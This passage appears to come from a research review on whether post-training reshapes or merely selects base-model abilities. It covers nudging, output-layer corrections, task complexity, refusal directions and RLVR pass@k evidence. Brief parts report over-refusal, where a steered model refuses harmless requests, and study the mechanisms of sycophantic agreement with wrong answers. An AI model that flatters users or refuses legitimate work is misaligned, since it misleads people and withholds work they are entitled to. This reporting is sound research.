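Yang and colleagues used the same method to test their explanation for the narrowing. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word whenever the base model's highest probability was low. They chose a small aligned model so that any effect would come from the words it added, not from greater ability.

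BF fell quickly on Just-Eval-Instruct, and more slowly but still significantly on MMLU. Most of the nudges came early in the answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that a few stylistic tokens are enough to lower a base model's BF to the level typical of aligned models. They don't explain the slower fall on MMLU. The base model may have had less variety to lose there, since its BF on science questions at a low temperature was already close to the aligned version's. The uncertain steps on exam questions may also concern the solution itself, which a stylistic word does little to determine.

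The conclusion is plausible, but the method itself causes part of the fall in branching factor. In nudging, an aligned model replaces the base model at the steps where the base model is most uncertain, and the aligned model is usually more certain. This lowers the average branching factor even if the added words have no effect on what follows. Suppose a base model writes 100-token answers with 20 effective options at ten steps and 1.3 at each of the other 90. If the aligned model replaces the ten uncertain tokens and has 1.2 options at each, the average falls even though the other 90 steps are unchanged.

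| Case | BF at the ten uncertain steps | BF at the other 90 | BF of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 20 | 1.3 | 1.71 |
| Nudged, no effect on later tokens | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.29 |
| Nudged, later tokens more predictable | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.11 |

BF falls sharply in both nudged cases, but only the last one supports the hypothesis. To tell them apart, we need the BF of the tokens the base model wrote itself.

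Even that comparison could mislead, because the base model writes in a nudged answer only when its highest probability is above the threshold. This selects for predictable tokens, so they would have a lower branching factor than the full set of tokens in an ordinary base-model answer, even if nudging had no effect on later text. Researchers would need to apply the same threshold to both answers and also count how often the base model falls below it.

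The timing of the nudges gives some indication of the result of such a count. If the added words didn't make later text more predictable, the base model might have needed nudges throughout the answer. Most came early, so its later predictions were evidently fairly certain. But base models usually become more predictable as they write, even without nudges. The early nudges are evidence of steering only if an ordinary base-model answer has more uncertain steps later on than a nudged one does.

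Yang and colleagues attribute their result to a short opening in an aligned style, but in their experiment the aligned model could step in at any point. A cleaner experiment would have the aligned model write only the first five words and the base model write the rest. It should also test five-word openings written by a person or by another base model, because any sensible opening might lower the branching factor by ruling out many other continuations. The hypothesis holds only if openings in an aligned style lower it more.

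Even if nudging lowers a base model's branching factor to that of an aligned model, the two may still differ in what they write and how fully they answer. Lake and colleagues found that aligned models combine several possible answers into one response, and a nudged model could be just as predictable without doing this.

Nudging can show that a few words are enough to make a base model predictable, but not that tuning lowers BF the same way. Tuning might also sharpen the distribution at every later step, whatever the opening. Researchers could check this by giving the base and aligned models the same openings and comparing BF over the rest of the answer. Yang's dissertation includes the nudging experiment with the same models and conclusion, so it isn't an independent replication.

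### Leaving the uncertain steps to the base model

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combine base and aligned models for the opposite purpose, to preserve variety. They start from a trade-off between variety and quality. When they sampled ten answers to each open-ended prompt, the base version of Llama-3-8B produced an average of 8.1 answers with distinct meanings, and the aligned version produced 2.6. But a reward model scored the aligned answers at 7.62 on average and the base model's at 1.28.

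Wang and colleagues' method, BACo, decides at each word whether the base model or the aligned model writes it. One rule chooses the base model when the highest probability it gives any next word is below a threshold. Fei and colleagues give these same steps to the aligned model, but Wang and colleagues reason that a step with many plausible continuations is a good place for variety. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the words, so users can choose how much quality to trade for variety.

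Other rules depend on the kind of word. For example, the aligned model might write punctuation and formatting, or function words such as "and" and "if". Combining the two types of rule gave the best results. One version has the aligned model write all function words and uses the base model's probabilities to decide which model writes each remaining word.

Wang and colleagues tested BACo with Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models on instructions, dialogue and creative writing, using 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. Their best version improved a combined score for diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest existing methods, and human judgements also supported the improvement. The existing methods included nudging, higher temperatures and asking one model for several answers in a row.

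BACo's success supports part of the selection view. The aligned model seems able to maintain much of the answers' quality through style and structure, while the base model chooses many of the content words and supplies variety. If quality depended on the aligned model choosing every content word, the answers should be much worse.

BACo is harder to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' reading of the nudging experiment. If a few aligned words made everything after them predictable, a method that adds such words throughout an answer should lose most of the base model's variety. Perhaps the aligned words narrow what follows but still leave the base model real choices at some steps, which BACo keeps and nudging would remove.

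The comparison is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues used smaller models and measured differences between answers instead of BF. Measuring the base model's entropy at the same steps under both methods would be more informative. If entropy stayed high at the steps BACo assigns to the base model, even after many words from the aligned model, much of the fall in BF in the nudging experiment probably came from replacing uncertain tokens.

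## What tuning adds beyond format and style

Prompts and nudging can bring out much of an aligned model's behaviour in a base model without changing it, but the base model still falls short, mostly in maths and knowledge. These gaps are the best argument that tuning reshapes behaviour. If a base model has the right style and still does worse than its aligned version, tuning has probably done more than teach style. To make this argument, researchers have to separate style from everything else that tuning changes.

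### Changing only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) separates superficial knowledge from the rest of what alignment adds by looking at the model's output layer. A language model's earlier layers turn text into a list of numbers called a hidden state, h. The output layer, a matrix W, turns h into a score for every token, Wh. Chen and colleagues kept a base model's earlier layers fixed and added a trainable correction, ΔW, to the matrix, so the scores became (W + ΔW)h.

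They trained the correction to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting next-token distribution and the aligned model's. They avoided training on new example answers because those might have added knowledge the aligned model lacked. They call the knowledge that the correction can capture "superficial knowledge", because the correction changes which token the model picks but not how the model relates earlier tokens to each other.

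The correction was enough for safety. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the Llama 2 base models' answers got the worst possible harmfulness rating 66% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 13-billion one. The correction lowered both figures to zero, the same as for the aligned versions. Toxicity scores on a second test, Toxigen, also fell to zero. But a model could get a perfect score on AdvBench by giving every request the same stock refusal.

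The correction helped less on maths problems from GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and of truthful, informative answers on TruthfulQA.

| Model | GSM8K: base / corrected / aligned | TruthfulQA: base / corrected / aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 34 / 66 / 68 |
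| Llama 2 13B | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 23 / 55 / 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 33 / 64 / 75 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 40 / 65 / 74 |

Chen and colleagues calculate that the correction recovered 58% of the Llama 2 models' gain in maths and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. In maths, it recovered only 25% of the gain for Mistral and 38% for Qwen. (TruthfulQA results come from 100 questions per model, so a gap as small as 66 to 68 means nothing.)

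The corrected model still fails on a problem in which a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model adds the three prices without multiplying by the quantities and gets $203. The corrected model opens with "To find the total cost" and works out all three products correctly, but adds them up to $894 instead of $694. The aligned model gets the sum right. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning also improves how well a model reasons and combines information from its context.

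The example also supports the selection view. The correction can't do multiplication, so the unchanged layers must have worked out the products once the model had started the right way. A related experiment by Chen and colleagues also supports this view. They extracted a version of the correction that works on token scores from the 7-billion-parameter model and applied it to both model sizes. It raised the smaller model's maths score by 7.4 percentage points and the larger one's by 10.2, so the larger base model evidently supplied some of the improvement itself.

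The wrong digit is also weak evidence of a missing ability. Chen and colleagues always took the model's most likely token, so a model that gave the right digit a probability of 45% and the wrong one 50% would fail every time. Even if the correction really did fail, the base model might still have the ability, because a prompt can also change the hidden states, without changing any weights. The part of tuning's effect that a correction at the output layer can't reproduce is therefore only an upper limit on what tuning added.

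In the experiment, the distributions of the base and aligned models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, where the correction brought the divergence close to zero. Nearly identical distributions have nearly identical entropies, so a change to the output layer must be able to reproduce the low branching factor at the start of an aligned answer. The divergence at later tokens was harder to remove. If this pattern also holds for open-ended prompts, the largest gap in branching factor comes from the shallowest change.

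### More examples, fewer reasoning mistakes

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* argues that tuning reshapes behaviour, based on how accuracy changes with the amount of training data. The researchers used SFT to train Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 or as many as were available. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The curve must flatten eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it hadn't flattened after a few hundred examples, when one might expect it to if tuning taught only style.

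To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers of Llama 3 models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training sets, which had 7,500 examples for maths and 2,700 for multi-step questions. The researchers conclude that a model's capabilities don't come entirely from pre-training, because tuning can improve its reasoning or teach it to apply its reasoning effectively. These are very different claims, and the second is close to what the selection view predicts, because the model would be learning to apply reasoning it already had.

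The same work casts doubt on the human and automated comparisons that supported LIMA. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 maths examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24%.

The researchers also tested whether tuning helps a model absorb new facts. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff. A direct question might ask who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question might ask who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version trained on older facts to reason in steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

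| | Base: direct / two-step | Reasoning-trained: direct / two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the events | 8 / 12 | 32 / 27 |
| After training on the events | 65 / 37 | 81 / 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 / 34 | 86 / 71 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning training makes a model better at learning new knowledge and at using it. The results of training on the events don't clearly support the claim about learning. The base model gained 57 points on direct questions and the reasoning-trained model 49, while on two-step questions they gained 25 and 28. The reasoning-trained model mostly kept its existing lead. The evidence is better for facts in the prompt, where the reasoning-trained model gained 44 points on two-step questions and the base model 22. However, the base model also missed half of the direct questions when the prompt contained the answer, so part of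 its trouble was probably with answering questions at all.

Other results from the same experiments fit the selection view better. A base model that was better at a task stayed better at every amount of tuning data, and larger models gained more from extra examples. In a later summary of this research, *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, Raghavendra is more modest about additional SFT, writing that a small amount gives the model a step-by-step style, and that more is useful but brings only marginal gains for the cost of collecting it.

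### What "already present" could mean

Part of the disagreement comes from wording. Zhou and colleagues wrote that models learn their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pre-training. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* drops the "almost" and adds the claim that a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task. Refuting this stronger version doesn't refute the original. But the original is hard to refute because it doesn't define knowledge or capability. A rise from 14.7% to 46.5% could mean that tuning gave the model new mathematical ability or that it brought out ability the model already had.

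Asking whether the base model could already produce the right answers doesn't settle the matter, because the softmax makes any text possible. Even a base model with random weights would pass that test. (Truncation removes some sequences completely, but then what a model "contains" would depend on the user's sampling settings.)

The claim that an answer is "already present" in the base model is useful only if it states how many samples are needed to find it. Suppose a base model gives a correct solution once in 1,000 attempts. About 3,000 samples will include at least one correct solution 95% of the time, which is practical if a program can check them. Now suppose the solution needs 100 particular tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 1%. The whole solution has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, so sampling will never produce it in practice, even though it is "already present" in the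 same sense as the first.

The effort needed to get a solution from a model can be measured by the number of samples, the length of a prompt or the number of training examples. Information theory gives all three a common unit, the bit. Singling out an outcome with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, which is 10 bits for a solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts and 664 bits for one with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. But a user who wanted only a single solution could write it down, so a sensible measure has to cover a whole task.

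### Counting the bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) provides such a measure. A task T consists of its possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule that scores the output. A program's score on the task is its average score over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ, written C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ. This generalises Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

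They then define C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model's weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference between the two:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small. A program that solves school maths problems from scratch would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. If the program can call a good enough base model, it may only need to supply a few worked examples in the prompt.

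No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any working program sets an upper limit. If a 5,000-bit program reaches 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that prompt the model, train it on a few stored examples, or add a small set of extra weights. They counted the Python script and its stored data, but not standard software libraries or the effort of finding the program.

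The programs that store text use the model to compress it. A token that the model predicts with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in 1,000 takes about ten. Text that the model already assigns a high probability therefore takes few bits to include, so the measure depends on what the model learned in pre-training.

Very short programs were surprisingly effective. The base models tested, from the SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 families, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. The scripts that supply a prompt take up 3,704 bits before the prompt is added, so if this program was one of them, its compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's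 BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

Higher scores required much longer programs. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long as the one that scored six points lower. Much longer programs did not substantially improve the score. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows rules such as writing only in lower case, the best results required a little over a megabyte.

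### The cost before and after tuning

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models with random weights, pre-trained models and post-trained ones. With random weights, the best program they found for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 architecture solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems. With pre-trained weights, the best program solved 67.6% but was about 5 million bits long. The best result on IFEval took 25 million bits. After tuning, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the results on either test. The researchers conclude that pre-training makes strong performance accessible and that tuning allows much shorter programs to reach it.

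That conclusion does not establish the selection view, because complexity would also fall if tuning taught an entirely new skill. The skill would then be in the tuned weights, and a short program could use it. The selection view depends on how short a program could bring the *pre-trained* model to the tuned model's performance. For SmolLM3, no program tested did so. The best maths result was 58.4% before tuning and 82.8% after, and the best IFEval result rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. A better program might exist, since the measurements give only upper limits on complexity, but reshaping explains these gains at least as easily as selection does.

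Two features of the experiment make the gains hard to interpret. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the developers of both model families included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, so the tuned models had been trained for these tests. The pre-trained versions also appear to come from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between that point and post-training, which may account for some of the improvement.

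The longest program in the results is probably far longer than it needs to be. Pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with a program of about 50 billion bits. That is roughly enough to store the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program seems to contain a complete retrained model. A program that instead stored the compressed training data, about 30 million bits, and repeated the same training run should produce the same weights.

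### Which arguments this settles

The measure puts several arguments for the hypothesis on one scale. LIMA showed that a small training set is enough, URIAL showed that a prompt is enough, and other researchers showed that changing a small fraction of the weights is enough. Each is a way to write a short program. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, small training sets at medium lengths, and extra weights at the longest.

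This definition also removes the apparent conflict with *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. Because it includes the required performance, a task can need few bits to reach 72% accuracy and very many to reach 90%, so both sides can be right about their own experiments. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how many bits count as superficial, and deliberately don't choose a number. Someone who cares about the last ten points of accuracy can still reasonably say that tuning is not superficial.

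Vergara-Browne and colleagues reject Chen and colleagues' argument more directly. When they retrained only the output layer of a pre-trained Olmo 3 model, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with the alternatives. They see no reason why knowledge should count as superficial only if a single matrix can extract it. This is a fair objection to the definition, since Llama 2 7B's output layer has about 131 million weights, which hold far more information than a prompt. But the objection doesn't explain away the finding that the output layer can account for refusals but not all of the arithmetic.

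The argument from new facts also remains unanswered. Most of the news events that the researchers used could each be described in a sentence, so a program of a few kilobytes could supply all 100, even though the base model doesn't know them. Under the formal definition, this isn't a counterexample, because answering 100 fixed questions is never a complex task, with or without a model. But that places the objection outside the hypothesis without answering it, since a small amount of information can still be what the model was missing.

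A similar point applies to the strongest claim on the other side. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that prompting alone can get base models to produce answers as similar to aligned models' answers as those answers are to each other. But the prompts included hints about the content of the response as well as examples. Hints also take bits to specify, and if each new question needs its own hints, a program has to contain a method of producing them.

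None of these measurements covers variety. The scoring rule applies to one input and one output, so a model that writes the same excellent poem every time could get the top score. Researchers could adapt the measure by scoring sets of ten poems for both quality and variety, then find how many bits it takes to restore a base model's variety to its aligned version. Verbalized sampling needs only a short prompt, which suggests that some of the lost variety can be restored with few bits.

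### Comparing models from the inside

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether tuned models reach the same answers as their base models by the same internal route or a new one. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and tuned versions of both. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied one hidden state at a time from the true run into the false run and checked whether the model's output moved towards "TRUE". A large shift marks a location that holds relevant knowledge.

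The resulting maps were almost the same before and after tuning. For Llama 3.1, the correlation between the base model and its aligned version was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Du and colleagues then copied hidden states between models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that tuning keeps the base model's representations of knowledge and develops new ones. Since the statements concerned simple facts that the base model could already judge, the new representations may be new forms of knowledge it already had.

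Du and colleagues also compared how the models represent truth. They took the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements as a "truthfulness direction". The directions were very similar across models. A detector built from the base model's hidden states classified statements from the aligned Llama model about as accurately as one built from the aligned model's own hidden states, with differences of less than four percentage points.

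Tuning evidently did change how the Llama model represents refusal, or at least what triggers it. Adding the aligned model's own refusal direction to its hidden states made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that a new output layer was enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. The experiments used different Llama generations, but both findings could hold for the same model, because Chen and colleagues tested what was enough to produce the behaviour, while Du and colleagues measured what tuning changed. Training adjusts all the layers and doesn't necessarily find the smallest change that works. As with nudging, a method that imitates tuning doesn't show how tuning itself works.

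Du and colleagues also tested whether entropy neurons cause the narrowing. These neurons, found in a model's last layers, make the next-token distribution sharper or flatter without changing the ranking of the tokens, much like a temperature setting. If tuning lowered the branching factor by altering them, base and aligned models should have different entropy neurons. But the two had mostly the same ones, with very similar weights, so Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. The comparison doesn't rule them out completely, because an unchanged neuron can still have a different effect if earlier layers activate it more strongly.

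More recent work also finds that tuned behaviour relies on components already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines why a model agrees with a wrong answer in its prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the components that retrieve the correct answer were nearly the same before and after tuning. The components that carry the stated opinion also existed in the base model, but tuning strengthened them. The ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same ten in the base model. Picking the strongest after tuning exaggerates the change somewhat, and a line fitted across these components gives a smaller increase of about a third.

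Tuning added no new mechanism here, but it changed the balance between two existing ones, which can reverse the model's answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues for a similar distinction between what a model represents and how it reads that out. It compares six base models with their tuned versions and follows three of them through each stage of post-training. If tuning mainly changes how a model reads out what it represents, a base model and its tuned version could hold the same knowledge and still give different answers.

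### Doing the same thing more reliably

A change in balance can have large effects on long tasks. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested base and tuned models from two families on SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems in which the model has to edit code, run tests and fix what fails. The base models could already do several parts of this work. But after a failed test, they made a valid new edit only 32% of the time in one family and 28% in the other, compared with 64% and 57% for the tuned models. The base and tuned models used different supporting software, so tuning may not account for the whole difference.

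If a problem requires three such recoveries in a row, all independent, a model that recovers 32% of the time gets through all three about 3% of the time, and one that recovers 64% of the time does so about 26% of the time. Doubling the reliability of each step makes success eight times as likely. With ten recoveries, the factor would be about 1,000, and a user who tried the base model a few hundred times would probably never see it succeed. The difference between selecting an ability and adding one then depends almost entirely on how many attempts we allow.

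## Whether reinforcement learning reaches beyond the base model

If the distinction between selecting an ability and adding one depends on how many attempts we allow, the obvious test is to give the base model many attempts. Researchers have done this mainly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can easily check thousands of attempts. If a base model with enough attempts solves every problem that its RLVR-trained version solves, the training has probably only made success more frequent.

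### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers average this over a set of problems, so the result depends on how p varies from problem to problem.

Suppose a base model is right 1% of the time on each problem, and its tuned version is right 90% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest.

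| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

Tuning raises accuracy on a single attempt from 1% to 45%, so the tuned model is far better for someone who wants one answer. But tuning also leaves the model unable to solve half the problems even with many attempts, a loss that single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure. The base and tuned models solve the same share of problems at 69 attempts, and beyond that the base model solves more.

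In practice, researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, counting the c correct ones, and computing the share of k-answer subsets that contain at least one correct answer. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, because 56 of the 252 subsets contain only wrong answers. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 67%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

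Failure at large k still doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If the model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as one in 2,700 (the 95% upper confidence bound).

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made pass@k the central evidence in this debate. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B against versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. They also tested models for programming and for image-based problems, where the starting models had already had some tuning. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with no worked examples in the prompt.

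The RLVR models were ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The pattern was nearly the same on a sample of programming problems, where the RLVR model solved one problem that the base model did not, and the base model solved four that the RLVR model did not.

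Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves using GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. The table shows results on held-out competition problems similar to those in the training set and on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems.

| Training steps | Competition: pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
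| 150 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with little loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps added only two or three points to pass@1, while pass@256 on the competition problems fell by more than four. So the narrowing seems to result more from continued training than from the learning that produced most of the gain. The abstract's claim that base models score higher when k is large is slightly too strong. All six RLVR algorithms in one comparison beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, although by about one point at most.

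Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RLVR model until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) gave a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than training without one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* concludes that all the reasoning paths of RLVR models already exist in the base model's distribution. Its direct evidence for this is thin; its pass@k curves support it much better. The direct test used 16 answers from the RLVR model to each of two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on these answers was about as low as on its own most typical ones. But perplexity averages over every token, so a single decisive step may barely change it. If a 1,000-token solution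 contains one step that the base model would take once in a million attempts, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

### Problems gained and lost

A pass@k score can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore compared models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the RLVR model solved it within the sampling budget, and as lost if only the starting model did. The budget was 4,096 or 8,192 answers per question for most maths comparisons and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other subjects.

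| RLVR model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B (version 2) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (maths only, 256 answers) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but in some rows the difference could be due to chance. If training had no effect on which questions a model can solve, some results would still change by chance, with losses and gains equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 23 to 16 would then occur about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 104 to 83 about one time in seven. ProRL's split of 175 to 48 would almost never occur by chance.

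Wu and colleagues also show that ideal training wouldn't cause these losses. If RLVR reached the KL-penalised optimum exactly, every correct answer to a problem would become more likely by the same factor, so pass@k could never fall at any k. If a trained model no longer solves some problems that its base model solved, then training has made some correct answers rarer, rather than only selecting correct behaviour from the base model.

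This may be partly because RLVR trains the model only on its own attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight, there is a 99% chance that all eight fail, in which case the model learns nothing about how to solve it. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the model.

SFT doesn't have this limit, because its training solutions come from outside the model. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher at k = 1 (41% against 36%), but SFT scored higher at k = 256 (67% against 55%). The base model's pass@256 was 63%, so SFT extended the model's reach and DAPO reduced it. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from a stronger reasoning model (trained on its output) beat its base model at every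 k.

The branching factor (BF) is a poor guide to what a model can solve. In the stage-by-stage measurements on story writing, SFT often lowered BF more than preference tuning did, yet on maths SFT can widen the range of problems a model solves. RLVR can raise BF while narrowing that range. The first ProRL model had an average token entropy of 0.52 nats, compared with 0.44 for its starting model, which is roughly a rise in BF from 1.55 to 1.68. Although it had more choices at each step, its final answers became less varied, with their entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66 nats, and the problems it could no longer solve outnumbered those it newly could.

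### Lucky guesses

One reply to the pass@k evidence is that base models often reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. Language models can guess better by ruling out implausible numbers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure than Pass@K, called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if its chain of thought, the written reasoning, is also correct. If, for example, 1% of a model's answers are right but only a tenth of those have sound reasoning, Pass@256 is 92% and CoT-Pass@256 is 23%.

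The researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain of thought several times, and they checked some of its verdicts by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the DAPO-trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k up to 1,024 under the stricter measure, which also requires a correct chain of thought. The 2025 result is more useful because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

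The advantage didn't appear on every benchmark. On MATH500 and another competition set, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, so RLVR had little room to improve on it. RLVR also did not improve results on Minerva, possibly because the training had covered only maths problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rewarding the final answer should improve the reasoning. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 20% of chains are sound, and sound chains give the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. A sound chain then scores 1.46 on average and an unsound one −0.36, so training makes sound chains more common. This holds as long as sound chains give the right answer more often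 than unsound ones.

But the theorem concerns averages. An unsound chain that reaches the right answer still gets the full reward, and Wen and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of correct answers to easier training problems still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps. The theorem is also compatible with the selection view, since it describes sound chains becoming more frequent and doesn't show that the base model lacked them.

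Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that models can guess correct answers, so they read the reasoning themselves. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, after they removed those that were easy to guess, the base model had a sound chain for five of the six clear cases and the RLVR model for four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing inflates both models' scores. Programming provides better evidence, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves crossed there too.

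So lucky guesses probably account for much of the base model's recovery on the AIME, but not for the overall pattern. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. With 1,024 attempts per problem, even rare errors in judging a chain of thought could change the result, and a judge might mark a base model's untidy but valid solution as incomplete.

### Longer training and combined skills

A second reply is that earlier RLVR runs were too short and too narrow. In 2025, Liu and colleagues suggested that these experiments had often covered only one subject, such as maths, and had stopped before the model could really explore. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. It trains with GRPO, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The resets let the model keep moving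 away from where it started. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model could do things the starting model could not.

*The Invisible Leash* directly tests this claim, and four of its eight authors also worked on ProRL. It includes tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The ProRL work had highlighted some of these tasks as hard for the starting model. The ProRL model had trained on Reasoning Gym data and usually followed the required answer format, while the starting model often didn't. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the prompts and accepted equivalent formats, so a correct fraction in the wrong notation no longer counted as a failure.

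| Task | One attempt: starting model / ProRL | Largest k | At largest k: starting model / ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% / 18% | 8,192 | 100% / 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% / 88% | 4,096 | 90% / 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% / 10% | 16,384 | 34.5% / 49% |
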